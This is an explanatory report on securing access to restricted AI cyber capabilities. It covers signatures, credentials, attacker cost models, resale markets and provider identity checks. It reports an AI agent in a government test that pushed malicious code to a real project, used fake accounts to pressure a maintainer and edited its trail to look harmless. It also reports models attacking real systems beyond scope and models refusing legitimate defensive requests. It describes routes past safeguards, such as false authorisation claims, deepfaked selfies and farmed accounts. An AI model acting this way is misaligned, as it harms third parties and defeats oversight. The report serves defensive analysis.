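# Cryptographic authorisation of AI capabilities: how credentials, keys, hardware attestation and records work, and what attackers can still do

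## What it means to authorise an AI capability, and who would forge the permission

Cryptographic authorisation of AI capabilities uses digital signatures, protected keys and tamper-evident records to decide who may have an AI system do something restricted. Most restricted capabilities are both useful and dangerous. A security team can use an exploit, which is code that breaks into a system through a flaw, to show a client where its defences fail, but a thief can use the same code to break in. Developers therefore withhold some models from the public. iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, through a programme for defensive security work called Project Glasswing, and without the safety filters built into its generally available model, Fable 5. Somebody then has to decide whether a request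 really comes from an invited user, and what that user may do.

### Why a typed claim proves nothing

Anyone can type "I am an authorised tester", and a language model receives the same text whoever types it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that posed as staff of legitimate security firms doing defensive tests. The group used the company's Claude model to attack roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. The pretence worked until the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection.

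A model can react by distrusting every such claim, but it will then refuse some honest testers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. Removing the mention from the same tasks lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models refused half of the prompts that combined a claim of permission with words like "exploit" or "payload". The models are old and the researchers sorted the prompts by keyword, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the trade-off between helping liars and refusing honest testers does not depend on them.

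Questioning a user does not reliably establish their identity either. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, told five models that the user was one of their developers, and all five rejected the claim. They then asked each model to devise a test. Claude refused, and ChatGPT wrote questions but maintained that good answers could show only knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote questions, marked the answers and accepted the claimed identity, although they had no record to check the answers against. The person who took Llama's test had used public information about the model family. The damage was limited to the conversation. Qwen and Mistral reported that the new status changed no permissions, and Llama still refused to hand over hostnames and keys. The damage would spread if an application copied the word "verified" into an agent's memory and a later step treated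 it as fact. Abbas and Xu conclude that a component outside the model must establish identity, and that nothing a model writes should be able to create or change it.

### Two permissions and two grantors

"Permission" here means two things. One is permission to use a restricted capability of a model, which the model's provider grants. The other is permission for an AI agent (a model that uses tools and takes many steps with little supervision) to act on somebody else's systems. Only the owner of those systems can grant that.

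Suppose a security-testing firm has a contract to attack one client's web servers. The firm's agent finds a likely weakness and requests a working exploit from a restricted model. (The case adapts one in vibeagentmaking's *Why Provenance Makes Dangerous AI Tools Safe to Deploy* (2026), a blog post that promotes its publisher's own protocol.) The provider has to decide whether this agent may have an exploit at all. Without the provider's approval, the model should refuse the request, though the firm may still test the servers under its contract with whatever other tools it owns. The client must also have agreed that the agent may use the exploit on those servers; otherwise the firm is breaking in, even if the provider has approved it. The case is awkward because the provider would like evidence of the client's consent, and the client is not in the conversation.

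Zhou and Zhang (2026) generalise the point in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. They argue that each trust boundary in an agent's work needs its own authorisation decision, and that a valid permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next. Access to a document, for instance, need not include authority to send it to anyone. At the boundary between an agent and an outside service, South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, want the service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for the specific actions it attempts. The user here is the principal, meaning the person or organisation whose authority the request relies on, and passing some of that authority to the agent is called delegation.

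### Hashes, signatures and the people who use them

Cryptographic authorisation relies mainly on two tools. The first is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fixed-length value. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same value, but changing even one digit in the file gives a completely different one. Computing a hash takes almost no time, while finding a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one would take about 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make. A hash can therefore stand in for the document it was computed from.

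A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private key *sk* secret and publishes the public key *pk*. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes its hash *h* = H(*m*) and the signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *h*), then sends *m* and *s*. The recipient hashes the received message and runs Verify(*pk*, *h*, *s*), which accepts or rejects the signature. If anyone has altered the message on the way, the hash differs and the check fails. Without *sk*, nobody has a realistic chance of producing a signature that passes.

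A valid signature gives a very strong guarantee that someone with the use of *sk* signed exactly these bytes. It does not show that the rightful owner controlled the key at the time, or that the signed statement is true.

A credential is a signed statement of what its holder is, or is allowed to do. In the running case, the client is the issuer and signs a statement that the firm's agent may test certain servers until a certain date. Those limits on actions, targets and period are the credential's scope. The agent is the holder and presents the credential to the model's provider. The provider is the verifier and checks the signature with the client's public key. The provider also needs evidence that the key belongs to the client, usually a statement linking the two, signed by an institution the provider already trusts. A key or institution that the verifier accepts without further proof is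 its trust anchor. An attacker who gets a false key accepted as the client's can forge credentials without breaking the signature scheme.

A second difficulty is that a credential is a file, which anyone can copy. A verifier that accepts it from whoever presents it is treating it as a bearer token, so a thief can use a copy as well as the owner can use the original. The remedy is to include the holder's public key in the credential before the issuer signs it. The verifier then asks for proof of possession by sending the presenter a fresh random number to sign with the matching private key. A thief who has copied only the credential can't sign the number, and replaying a recording of an earlier answer fails because the number has changed.

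### What each kind of evidence leaves unproved

Authentication, authorisation, attestation and provenance each support a different claim, though discussions of AI access often conflate them. A system can get one right while the others fail.

Authentication establishes who is making a request. It can show the provider that a request came from the testing firm's agent, but not whether a client hired the firm. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) expresses this as AuthN(*A*) ⇏ AuthZ(*q*), meaning that knowing the identity of agent *A* does not settle whether its request *q* is allowed. The request *q* consists of seven items: the agent's identifier, the action, the resource it touches, the circumstances, the version of the policy that applies, a one-time number and a time. Permission for one request does not cover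 another that differs in even one item, so an agent allowed to use an exploit against one server needs separate permission to use it against another.

Authorisation checks whether a particular request falls within a permission. It does not show that the action that runs is the one the verifier approved, which is why Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández treat evidence of execution as a separate object. Nor does it establish the purpose of the request. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that an authorisation decision carries an estimate of what the user intends, and that calling the intent "verified" is misleading, because no later event can confirm an intention the way a bank balance confirms a payment. This seems right, and it limits every mechanism of this kind. A tester with a valid permission to attack a client's web application can copy the client's data for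 sale, and every step within scope will pass the check. vibeagentmaking acknowledges this limit too, although it has a protocol to promote.

Attestation is evidence, signed by hardware, about the software running on that hardware. It could show the client that the firm's agent runs the exact program the client's engineers reviewed. The program may still have flaws the engineers missed, and attestation of its code does not cover instructions the program receives later, including hostile ones hidden in a web page it reads.

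Provenance is a verifiable account of where an artifact, request or identity came from. It can link an AI agent to the firm that created it and to everything the agent has signed since. However, provenance doesn't show that a request was authorised, and anyone who steals the firm's signing key can produce requests that appear to come from the firm.

### What needs protecting, and from whom

A threat model states what a system protects and which attackers it expects. For restricted AI capabilities, the most urgent asset is the output. Nobody can recall a working exploit once the model has delivered it, so the check has to come first. The systems and data of people outside the transaction, such as the client and the client's customers, come next. The issuers' private keys matter as much as either, since whoever controls one can write new permissions at will. Honest testers also need to keep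 their access. A scheme also fails, though less visibly, if it shuts out the students in the competition that Campbell and colleagues studied.

The people who might try to get past the check differ a good deal in what they have and what they want.

| Attacker | Means | Motive | Likely route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | One account and some spare time | Curiosity, a shortcut | Types a false claim |
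| Reseller | Many accounts and ways to pay | Profit on access | Obtains genuine access and sells it on |
| Criminal group | Money, stolen passwords and documents | Theft, extortion | Buys or steals a credential |
| Insider | A valid credential, perhaps signing rights | Money, grievance, pressure from outside | Misuses a real permission or signs a false one |
| State | Staff, patience, front companies, legal power over firms | Espionage, sabotage | Builds a plausible firm or compromises an issuer |
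| AI agent exceeding its authority | Its operator's access, speed, persistence | Completing the assigned task | Acts outside its scope, invents identities |

Several of these attackers do not forge anything. The reseller and the insider present genuine credentials, which pass a signature check every time. Well-equipped attackers also do not always use their most advanced methods. The state-sponsored group of 2025 relied on a false claim, a method open to any casual user, presumably because it was enough.

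An AI agent belongs on the list even when nobody has told it to attack anyone. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked several of them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by the model Mythos 5. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), published that October, describes the worst run, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public notes on how to reuse the accounts it had set up, and later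 agents found and used them.

The conditions were unusual because AISI had opened internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that no solution existed within the rules. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. But AISI notes that the behaviour also appeared when the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly.

None of this involved breaking cryptography. The agent had genuine permission to attack a simulated network, but it continued outside that network. The fake accounts were Sybil identities, many apparent people controlled by one party, and they were possible because the agent could open new accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub as needed.

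A clearer statement of the limits might have made the attack less likely without ruling it out. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the running summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was live, and let the model continue with simulated tools. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 would usually answer, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. Adding a section headed DO NOT ATTACK reduced this to 3 samples in 25. The researchers asked the questions separately from the resumed task, and six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they said, when questioned, that an attack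 would harm real people. The exception, Opus 5.5, showed more signs in its reasoning of suspecting a test. An operator would normally put such limits in the prompt rather than a summary, so the 3 in 25 may overstate the risk. But a written limit in the model's context evidently influences what the agent does without reliably preventing an attack.

Sometimes the written limits are wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. A more obedient model would not necessarily have helped, because the instructions misdescribed the targets. A gateway that allowed traffic only to addresses on a correct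 signed list would have blocked the connection regardless of what the model believed about the targets.

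## What a forged authorisation costs and what it is worth

Most of the attackers described above want a return on their effort. A criminal group that spends $10,000 to get a false authorisation accepted, and earns $4,000 before someone cancels it, loses $6,000 and probably won't try again. Security economists compare attackers' spending and earnings in this way for attacks in general, and the same comparison can be used to measure mechanisms as different as an identity check and a hardware key.

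### When an attack pays

An attack on an authorisation system pays when

*V* × *n* × *T* > *F* + *R* + *P*

On the left, *V* is the value of one use of the restricted capability, *n* is the number of uses per day, and *T* is the number of days until someone revokes the credential. On the right, *F* is the fixed cost of getting the false authorisation accepted. *R* covers running costs, such as model usage and the servers that hide the attacker's location. *P* is the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught times the cost of getting caught.

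Defenders can change any of these terms. A narrow scope lowers *V*, because permission to attack one named server is worth less to a thief than permission to attack any server. Monitoring shortens *T*, and good records raise *P*. But most mechanisms in this field are designed to raise *F*.

An attacker usually has several routes to a false authorisation. Suppose one try by route *i* costs *c*ᵢ and succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ. If the tries are independent, the attacker needs 1/*p*ᵢ of them on average and should expect to spend *c*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ. A sensible attacker takes the route where this figure is lowest, so

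*F* = minᵢ (*c*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

This minimum is the cost of forgery. It covers every way of getting a false authorisation accepted, including ways that aren't forgery in the everyday sense, such as buying a genuine credential from a thief.

In the running case, a criminal who wants exploits from the restricted model has to pass as an approved tester. All the numbers here are invented.

| Route | Cost per try | Chance of success | Expected cost |
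|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a stolen credential | $400 | 10% | $4,000 |
| Set up a sham testing firm and apply | $6,000 | 30% | $20,000 |
| Bribe an employee of an approved firm | $15,000 | 50% | $30,000 |
| Break into the issuer and steal its signing key | $200,000 | 10% | $2,000,000 |

Forging the authorisation costs $4,000. If each use is worth $50 and the criminal manages 20 uses a day for 10 days, the access earns $10,000. Running costs of $100 a day add $1,000, and a 2% chance of a $50,000 penalty adds an expected $1,000. The expected total cost is therefore $6,000, which leaves an expected profit of $4,000.

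Suppose the issuer spends heavily on protecting its signing key, raising the cost of stealing it from $2 million to $20 million. The criminal never planned to steal the key, so the profit is still $4,000. Doubling the price of a bribe has no effect either. If the provider instead demands proof of possession, which defeats copied credentials, the cheapest remaining route is the sham firm at $20,000, and the attack loses $12,000. *F* then stays at $20,000, however good the proof of possession, until the provider also checks applicants more carefully.

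Faster revocation can also make the attack unprofitable. If the credential lasts 5 days, the criminal earns $5,000 but spends $5,500. The criminal breaks even at a little over five and a half days.

If a route has several steps, the attacker must pay for all of them. A second check therefore helps only if it lies on the cheapest route. The calculation also assumes that tries are independent, which is doubtful. A verifier that detects nine failed attempts may block the tenth, which raises the attacker's cost, while an attacker who learns from each failure lowers it. *c*/*p* is also only an average. In the example, a criminal with $800 can afford two stolen credentials and has a 19% chance that at least one works, though the expected cost of success is five times that budget.

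### The economics behind the model

The cheapest-route rule descends from an old observation that an attacker needs one way in, while a defender has to close them all. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), illustrates it with a product containing a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker with 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender with 10 million hours finds thousands, but probably not that one. (Anderson puts the defender's chance of having found it after a year at 10%. The stated inputs give 1%, which makes the point stronger.)

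Anderson mentions one possible solution, making the security-critical part of a system small enough for testers to find all its bugs. This is a fair argument for cryptographic credentials, since the code that checks a signature is short, but keeping that code small does not help against a sham firm or a bribed employee.

Attackers don't always exploit the weakest point, though, and most internet users appear to come through each year unharmed. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that this is because someone who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average across all of them. Many attacks that would work on somebody therefore never happen. For example, knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million customers' dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

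This is less reassuring for restricted AI capabilities than for bank accounts. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, and so needs victims who are unusually valuable and whose value is visible from outside. The approved users of a restricted model come close to that description, because there are few of them, each holds something scarce, and a firm may well advertise that it has access.

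The defender has a budget as well. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much a firm should spend on protecting a set of information. Let *L* be the loss from a breach times the chance that anyone attempts one. Spending *z* lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds from *s*₀ to *s*(*z*), so the firm should choose *z* to maximise

(*s*₀ − *s*(*z*)) × *L* − *z*

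For two broad families of the function *s*, they prove that the best level of spending, *z*, never exceeds 37% of the expected loss and is usually well below that. If a firm expects to lose $1 million without extra protection, it should spend at most $370,000 on that protection. They also find that very vulnerable information may not be worth protecting, because the protection costs too much for what it achieves.

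Gordon and Loeb's assumptions limit how far their result applies to a model provider. They consider a single period and a risk-neutral firm, one that cares only about average outcomes. The firm faces one threat, whose probability stays fixed however much the firm spends on security, so the attacker never gives up or switches to another route. They also exclude national assets and catastrophic losses, which are among the main reasons for restricting a model's cyber capabilities.

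A more recent model does let the attacker respond. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, analyse a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits itself first and the other chooses its best reply. The defender invests in finding flaws and in repairing the damage after a break-in. The attacker sees this and decides how much effort *a* to put into searching, at a cost of *c* per unit. The attacker finds a given flaw at rate *ra*, where *r* is the productivity of the search, and the defender finds and fixes it at rate *m*. The attacker therefore wins the race with probability *ra*/(*ra* + *m*). A successful attacker gains *w* per day until the defender repairs the system, which takes 1/*μ* days on average. The expected profit is

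(*w*/*μ*) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *ca*

Each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before, so an attacker who would lose money on the first unit does not search at all. The first unit brings in about *wr*/(*mμ*) and costs *c*. The attacker stays out when

*m* × *μ* ≥ *wr*/*c*

To deter an attacker, the rate of finding flaws times the rate of repairing them must be at least the attacker's daily gain times search productivity, divided by the cost of searching. Doubling the repair rate therefore deters an attacker as much as doubling the discovery rate.

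Majumdar and Chavan describe a race to find vulnerabilities, which differs from forging a credential in two ways. A provider can fix a software flaw before an attacker finds it, but can't block a sham firm that doesn't exist yet. Their attacker can also start with as little effort as they like, whereas a forger has to pay *F* before earning anything, which makes forgers somewhat easier to deter. Time matters in both cases. Revoking a credential is the counterpart of repairing a flaw, and doing it quickly discourages attacks as well as limiting their damage. Majumdar and Chavan also show that full deterrence can cost the defender more than the losses it would prevent. The defender's best choice is then to buy partial protection, or none, and accept continued attacks.

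### What resold access costs

Criminals already sell access to AI models, so we can compare the invented prices with some real ones, mostly taken from sellers' advertisements.

In 2026 Okta, a company that sells login software, found more than half a dozen such services on underground forums and messaging platforms. Sellers offer discounts of 70 to 90% on subscription prices. One of them, Poison Claude, says it charges 5 to 15% of the official price per token, the small chunk of text providers bill by. It says its prices are low because it pools accounts with free introductory credit, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new cloud customers.

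If that explanation is true, it puts a rough ceiling on the cost of a false account. Reselling $100 of credit at 5 to 15% of its face value brings in $5 to $15, or up to $30 if the account also earns the second $100 that Amazon offers for certain activity. If each account cost more than that, the service would lose money unless it had other income. Okta notes that sellers can also sell their customers' prompts, or advertise a leading model and deliver a cheaper one.

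Okta's own observations are more modest. Poison Claude's operators left part of their system exposed, and that part listed 881 users, 872 of them active. Another seller's offer of a ready-made account on an AI video service for $40 turned out to be a scam. Such scams raise the average cost of forgery. If only one $40 account in four worked, a working account would cost $160 on average. Anderson, drawing on the economist George Akerlof, describes how a market can collapse when buyers can't tell good products from bad, and a market in stolen access should be prone to this. Programs called "checkers", which test whether stolen data still works, are a partial remedy. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports that many sellers of stolen logins also advertise them.

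Okta also reports that it has not yet seen passkeys, which are login keys tied to a user's device, in any sign-up fraud it tracks. Okta, which sells passkey support, concludes that requiring them would make bulk fraud uneconomic. But the evidence fits equally well with fraudsters signing up wherever passkeys aren't required, as the cheapest-route rule would predict. It doesn't show what they would do if every provider required them.

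Unit 42, the threat research and incident response group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled thefts of exposed API keys, the secret codes that let a program use a model on a customer's account. The attackers fed the keys into resale services within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone discovered and stopped the theft. Kirk describes a software architect who received a bill for $25,000. These bills are better evidence than an advertisement, but they don't show how much the thieves earned.

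All of these figures are for ordinary access. Poison Claude offered Opus 4.8 and some older Claude models to customers who wanted them cheaply, anonymously or from a country where Anthropic doesn't sell. Neither Okta nor Unit 42 gives a price for access to an invitation-only model like Mythos 5. Such access should be harder to obtain, and it is worth more to a buyer, at least until an equivalent model is on sale elsewhere. A 90% discount on a chatbot subscription is very weak evidence of what that access costs or is worth.

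### Where the cost comparison misleads

States are the hardest attackers to fit into the inequality. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, applies the profit argument only to financially motivated crime, and accepts that high-assurance settings may justify protecting against every attack. An intelligence agency does not need to earn back what it spends, and its officers rarely face prosecution at home. Anderson adds that an agency's staff get credit for successful operations abroad, while their superiors may never learn of the damage that foreign agencies do in return.

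Agencies still have limited staff and time, so the right-hand side of the inequality can suggest which route a state will try first and how many targets it can pursue at once, even when no cost would deter it. The Chinese group that misused Claude in 2025 fits this pattern, since it chose the easiest lie available. The inequality fits an AI agent that exceeds its authority less well, because whoever runs the agent pays the bills and faces any prosecution.

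Reuse is a bigger problem for the model when the attacker is a criminal. The criminal in the example made 20 requests a day, but a reseller can share a single success among hundreds of customers, and according to Unit 42 the resale services can generate tens of millions of calls a day. *F* stays the same while *n* is far larger, so a cost of forgery that would deter a single user may be trivial to a reseller. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in websites' defences against bots, where further attempts got through at no measurable extra cost once an account was trusted. Limits on requests per credential therefore matter a good deal, as does any check that makes a shared credential fail.

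Some outputs also keep their value after revocation. A working exploit, for example, remains useful until the software's owner fixes the flaw. For such an output, *V* must include everything the attacker can do with it afterwards. If one exploit sells for $25,000, a single request more than covers the cost of the sham firm in the example, even if the provider revokes the credential an hour later. The provider therefore has to make *F* high enough that one successful request doesn't repay it, which is a much harder standard than the one the example began with.

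The inequality also leaves out harm to other people. If the thieves in Unit 42's case resold nearly $1 million of usage at Poison Claude's advertised rates, they would have earned between $50,000 and $150,000, so the victim lost at least six dollars for every dollar they gained. The gap could be far wider for an exploit. A criminal might earn a few thousand dollars from an attack that shuts down a hospital's computer systems for a week. A provider can use an attack's profitability to judge how likely it is, but needs a separate estimate of the harm to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

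Defenders also overlook losses that fall on others. Anderson's example is cash machine fraud. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered widespread fraud, although they spent more on security than American banks. A model provider that follows Gordon and Loeb's rule and counts only its own losses would spend too little, because exploits usually damage the systems of people who are not its customers.

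### How AI changes the prices

Breaking into an issuer's network is expensive in the example because it takes skilled people a long time. AI is making that labour much cheaper. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168 in model usage and took 15.4 hours. The median for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was $429 and 42.6 hours.

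A real attacker would face worse conditions. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The $168 also excludes the cost of getting such a model without its safeguards. That access is itself a restricted capability, so an attacker who forges an authorisation for it may then be able to forge others more cheaply.

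Cheaper labour can change which route is cheapest for an attacker. Suppose AI cut the cost of one attempt on the issuer's network from $200,000 to $300, with the chance of success still at 10%. Stealing the signing key would then cost $3,000 on average, less than buying a stolen credential. The institute's test does not show that any real issuer is this exposed, and a well-run issuer keeps its keys in hardware that a network intruder can't simply copy them from. But an issuer that had neglected its keys because stealing them was once the most expensive route would have made a serious mistake. Strengthening defences on a more expensive route makes no difference at current costs but can matter once those costs change, so defenders need to estimate them again when a much stronger model appears.

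Withholding the strongest models only partly keeps hacking capability from attackers. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on hacking puzzles from competitions, with a spending limit on each attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of them at $1.16 per solved puzzle. DeepSeek v4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download and run without a credential, solved 86.4% at $1.45. Competition puzzles are much easier than hardened networks, and these prices exclude human work.

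Kassianik and colleagues also found weak evidence that extra money helps attackers more than defenders. Raising DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 increased its success rate on the hacking puzzles from 76.1% to 86.4%. Doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score on questions about investigating past break-ins only from 73.0% to 73.9%. These results come from one model on two very different tests, and other models did well on the investigations for little money, so they are not enough to conclude that attackers gain more overall.

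AI should also lower the cost of searching a network for a way in more than the cost of other routes, because that search is nearly all skilled labour at a keyboard. Tampering with a server's hardware still requires physical access, and a bribe still has to be large enough to persuade the recipient.

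## Checking who is asking before access is granted

In the invented example, a sham testing firm became the criminal's easiest route once the provider demanded proof of possession. How hard it is to get such a firm approved depends on what the provider checks. Signatures are used only after approval, and they protect a mistaken approval as well as a correct one. Identity proofing means tying an applicant to a real person or organisation. Anthropic and OpenAI both combine it with a judgement about whether the applicant's work justifies the access.

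### An application to Anthropic

When Anthropic introduced its first Mythos model in April 2026, it chose the users itself. By October, paying customers could apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page for applicants, describes three tiers that relax the cyber safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models to different degrees.

| Tier | Typical work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
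|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

The testing firm in the running case needs Red Team Access because its agent requests working exploits. An administrator submits one application for the whole firm, with its legal name, address and business registration number. The administrator also shows a government photo ID to a phone camera and may have to take a live selfie. The firm describes its work and declares that it has certain security controls, including background checks on staff, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network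 traffic.

The applicant then has to show that it is a testing firm. One proof in the firm's own name can be enough. This could be a testing accreditation, full membership of an international forum of incident response teams, or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm with no such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, and two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

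Approval covers only work on the firm's own systems. To use Claude for clients, the firm needs a second approval, usually as a managed service. Its staff then operate Claude, and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that direct access carries the most risk because a malicious user can steer the model, whereas someone who receives only a patch or an alert cannot. Limiting clients to finished work reduces the risk less when the firm does security testing, because its report to a client may well include the exploit.

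Neither approval confirms that a particular client has agreed to a test. Company and government red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. Anthropic's published requirements for testing firms include no such check for each client, and a smaller firm has to document only one recent job. The programme therefore relies largely on an approved firm's honesty about whether each target has consented. This makes a false approval more valuable, because its holder can use it against many targets.

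For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. The applicant must show that it has authority to test such systems and must list the activities that Red Team Access doesn't allow. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to use Defense Access.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. With a few exceptions, OpenAI accepts individuals only for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, and reserves Daybreak Red for organisations. The tiers differ mainly in which models become less likely to refuse. Blue is enough for GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. The specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval.

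OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how organisations get access. The applicant fills in a form, and then Persona, the identity-checking company that Anthropic also uses, verifies the business. OpenAI then reviews whether the applicant is suitable, considering its identity, risk, intended use and ability to improve security more widely. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't publish a checklist of proofs, which makes it harder for a sham firm to know exactly what to prepare but also leaves honest applicants guessing.

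Approved organisations may use Daybreak only for internal work. Security companies that serve clients need to join a separate partner programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes this programme, which gives model access only to the partner and not to its clients.

Red access is much more useful to an attacker than Blue access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. For requests like these, a forged Blue approval would have given an attacker almost no extra help in August, so OpenAI could reasonably check Blue applicants less thoroughly than Red applicants. That may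 not be true for the newer models that Blue now covers.

### How a provider checks the evidence

Documents and selfies tie an account to a person. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the applicant must have the physical document in hand, and photocopies, screenshots and scans are rejected. A selfie check compares the face on the document with the face in front of the camera. A match is evidence that the person named on the document took part in the application, but not of their job or intentions.

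Public registries are harder to tamper with because the provider can consult them directly instead of relying on the applicant's copy. Anthropic asks for links to registries and certification directories, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. However, an impostor can copy a real firm's name and number from a registry. The provider therefore has to link the applicant to the entry, for example through an email address at the firm's domain, which Anthropic asks organisations to use if they have one.

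A genuine entry may also prove little. Registering a company is cheap in many countries. A CVE credit used to show that somebody had done skilled work, but AI models have made flaws much easier to find, so a sham firm might now earn a real credit at modest cost. Anthropic requires a firm to be at least a year old only if it lacks stronger proof, such as a CVE credit. However, Anthropic says that meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval, so its reviewers can still reject a firm that looks suspicious.

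Professional certificates, such as the OSCP for penetration testers, show that a named person passed an exam. The issuer can usually confirm this, but not that the person works for the applicant, so a sham firm could pay certified testers for the use of their names.

Declarations are the weakest evidence. Both companies call them attestations, although no hardware signs them and nobody outside the organisation has to check them. Anthropic can check a few of the declared controls itself, because its console keeps access off until the customer's API key settings meet the rules. It has no similar way to confirm that a firm ran background checks on its staff. A false declaration is easy to write, so any deterrent comes from the penalty term, *P*. That penalty deters established firms, which risk their access and reputation, more than sham firms, which have little to lose.

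An in-house team can instead submit externally audited evidence, such as an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for its employer's security management. This is much better than a bare declaration, but an auditor assesses how well an organisation protects itself, not whether it will misuse an exploit.

### Forged faces, hired people and farmed accounts

Refusing scans stops an applicant from submitting an edited image file, but a well-printed fake card can still look genuine through a phone camera. An attacker can try to pass the selfie check with a deepfake, a synthetic video that replaces the attacker's face with the one on the document. The attacker either shows the video to the camera or feeds it to the verification software in place of the camera's signal. Verifiers respond by asking people to move or by looking for signs of a substituted video feed. Image and video generators keep improving, so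 a check that catches most fakes now may catch far fewer within a year.

An attacker can avoid forging documents by hiring someone with a genuine passport to pass the check and hand over the account. Sellers can also farm such accounts, preparing them in bulk and selling them already verified. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes the initial identity check from the hardware key that protects later logins. The key makes an account hard to steal, but a seller can mail the key to the buyer. Asking for another selfie at unpredictable times would make such sales harder, because the seller would have to stay available.

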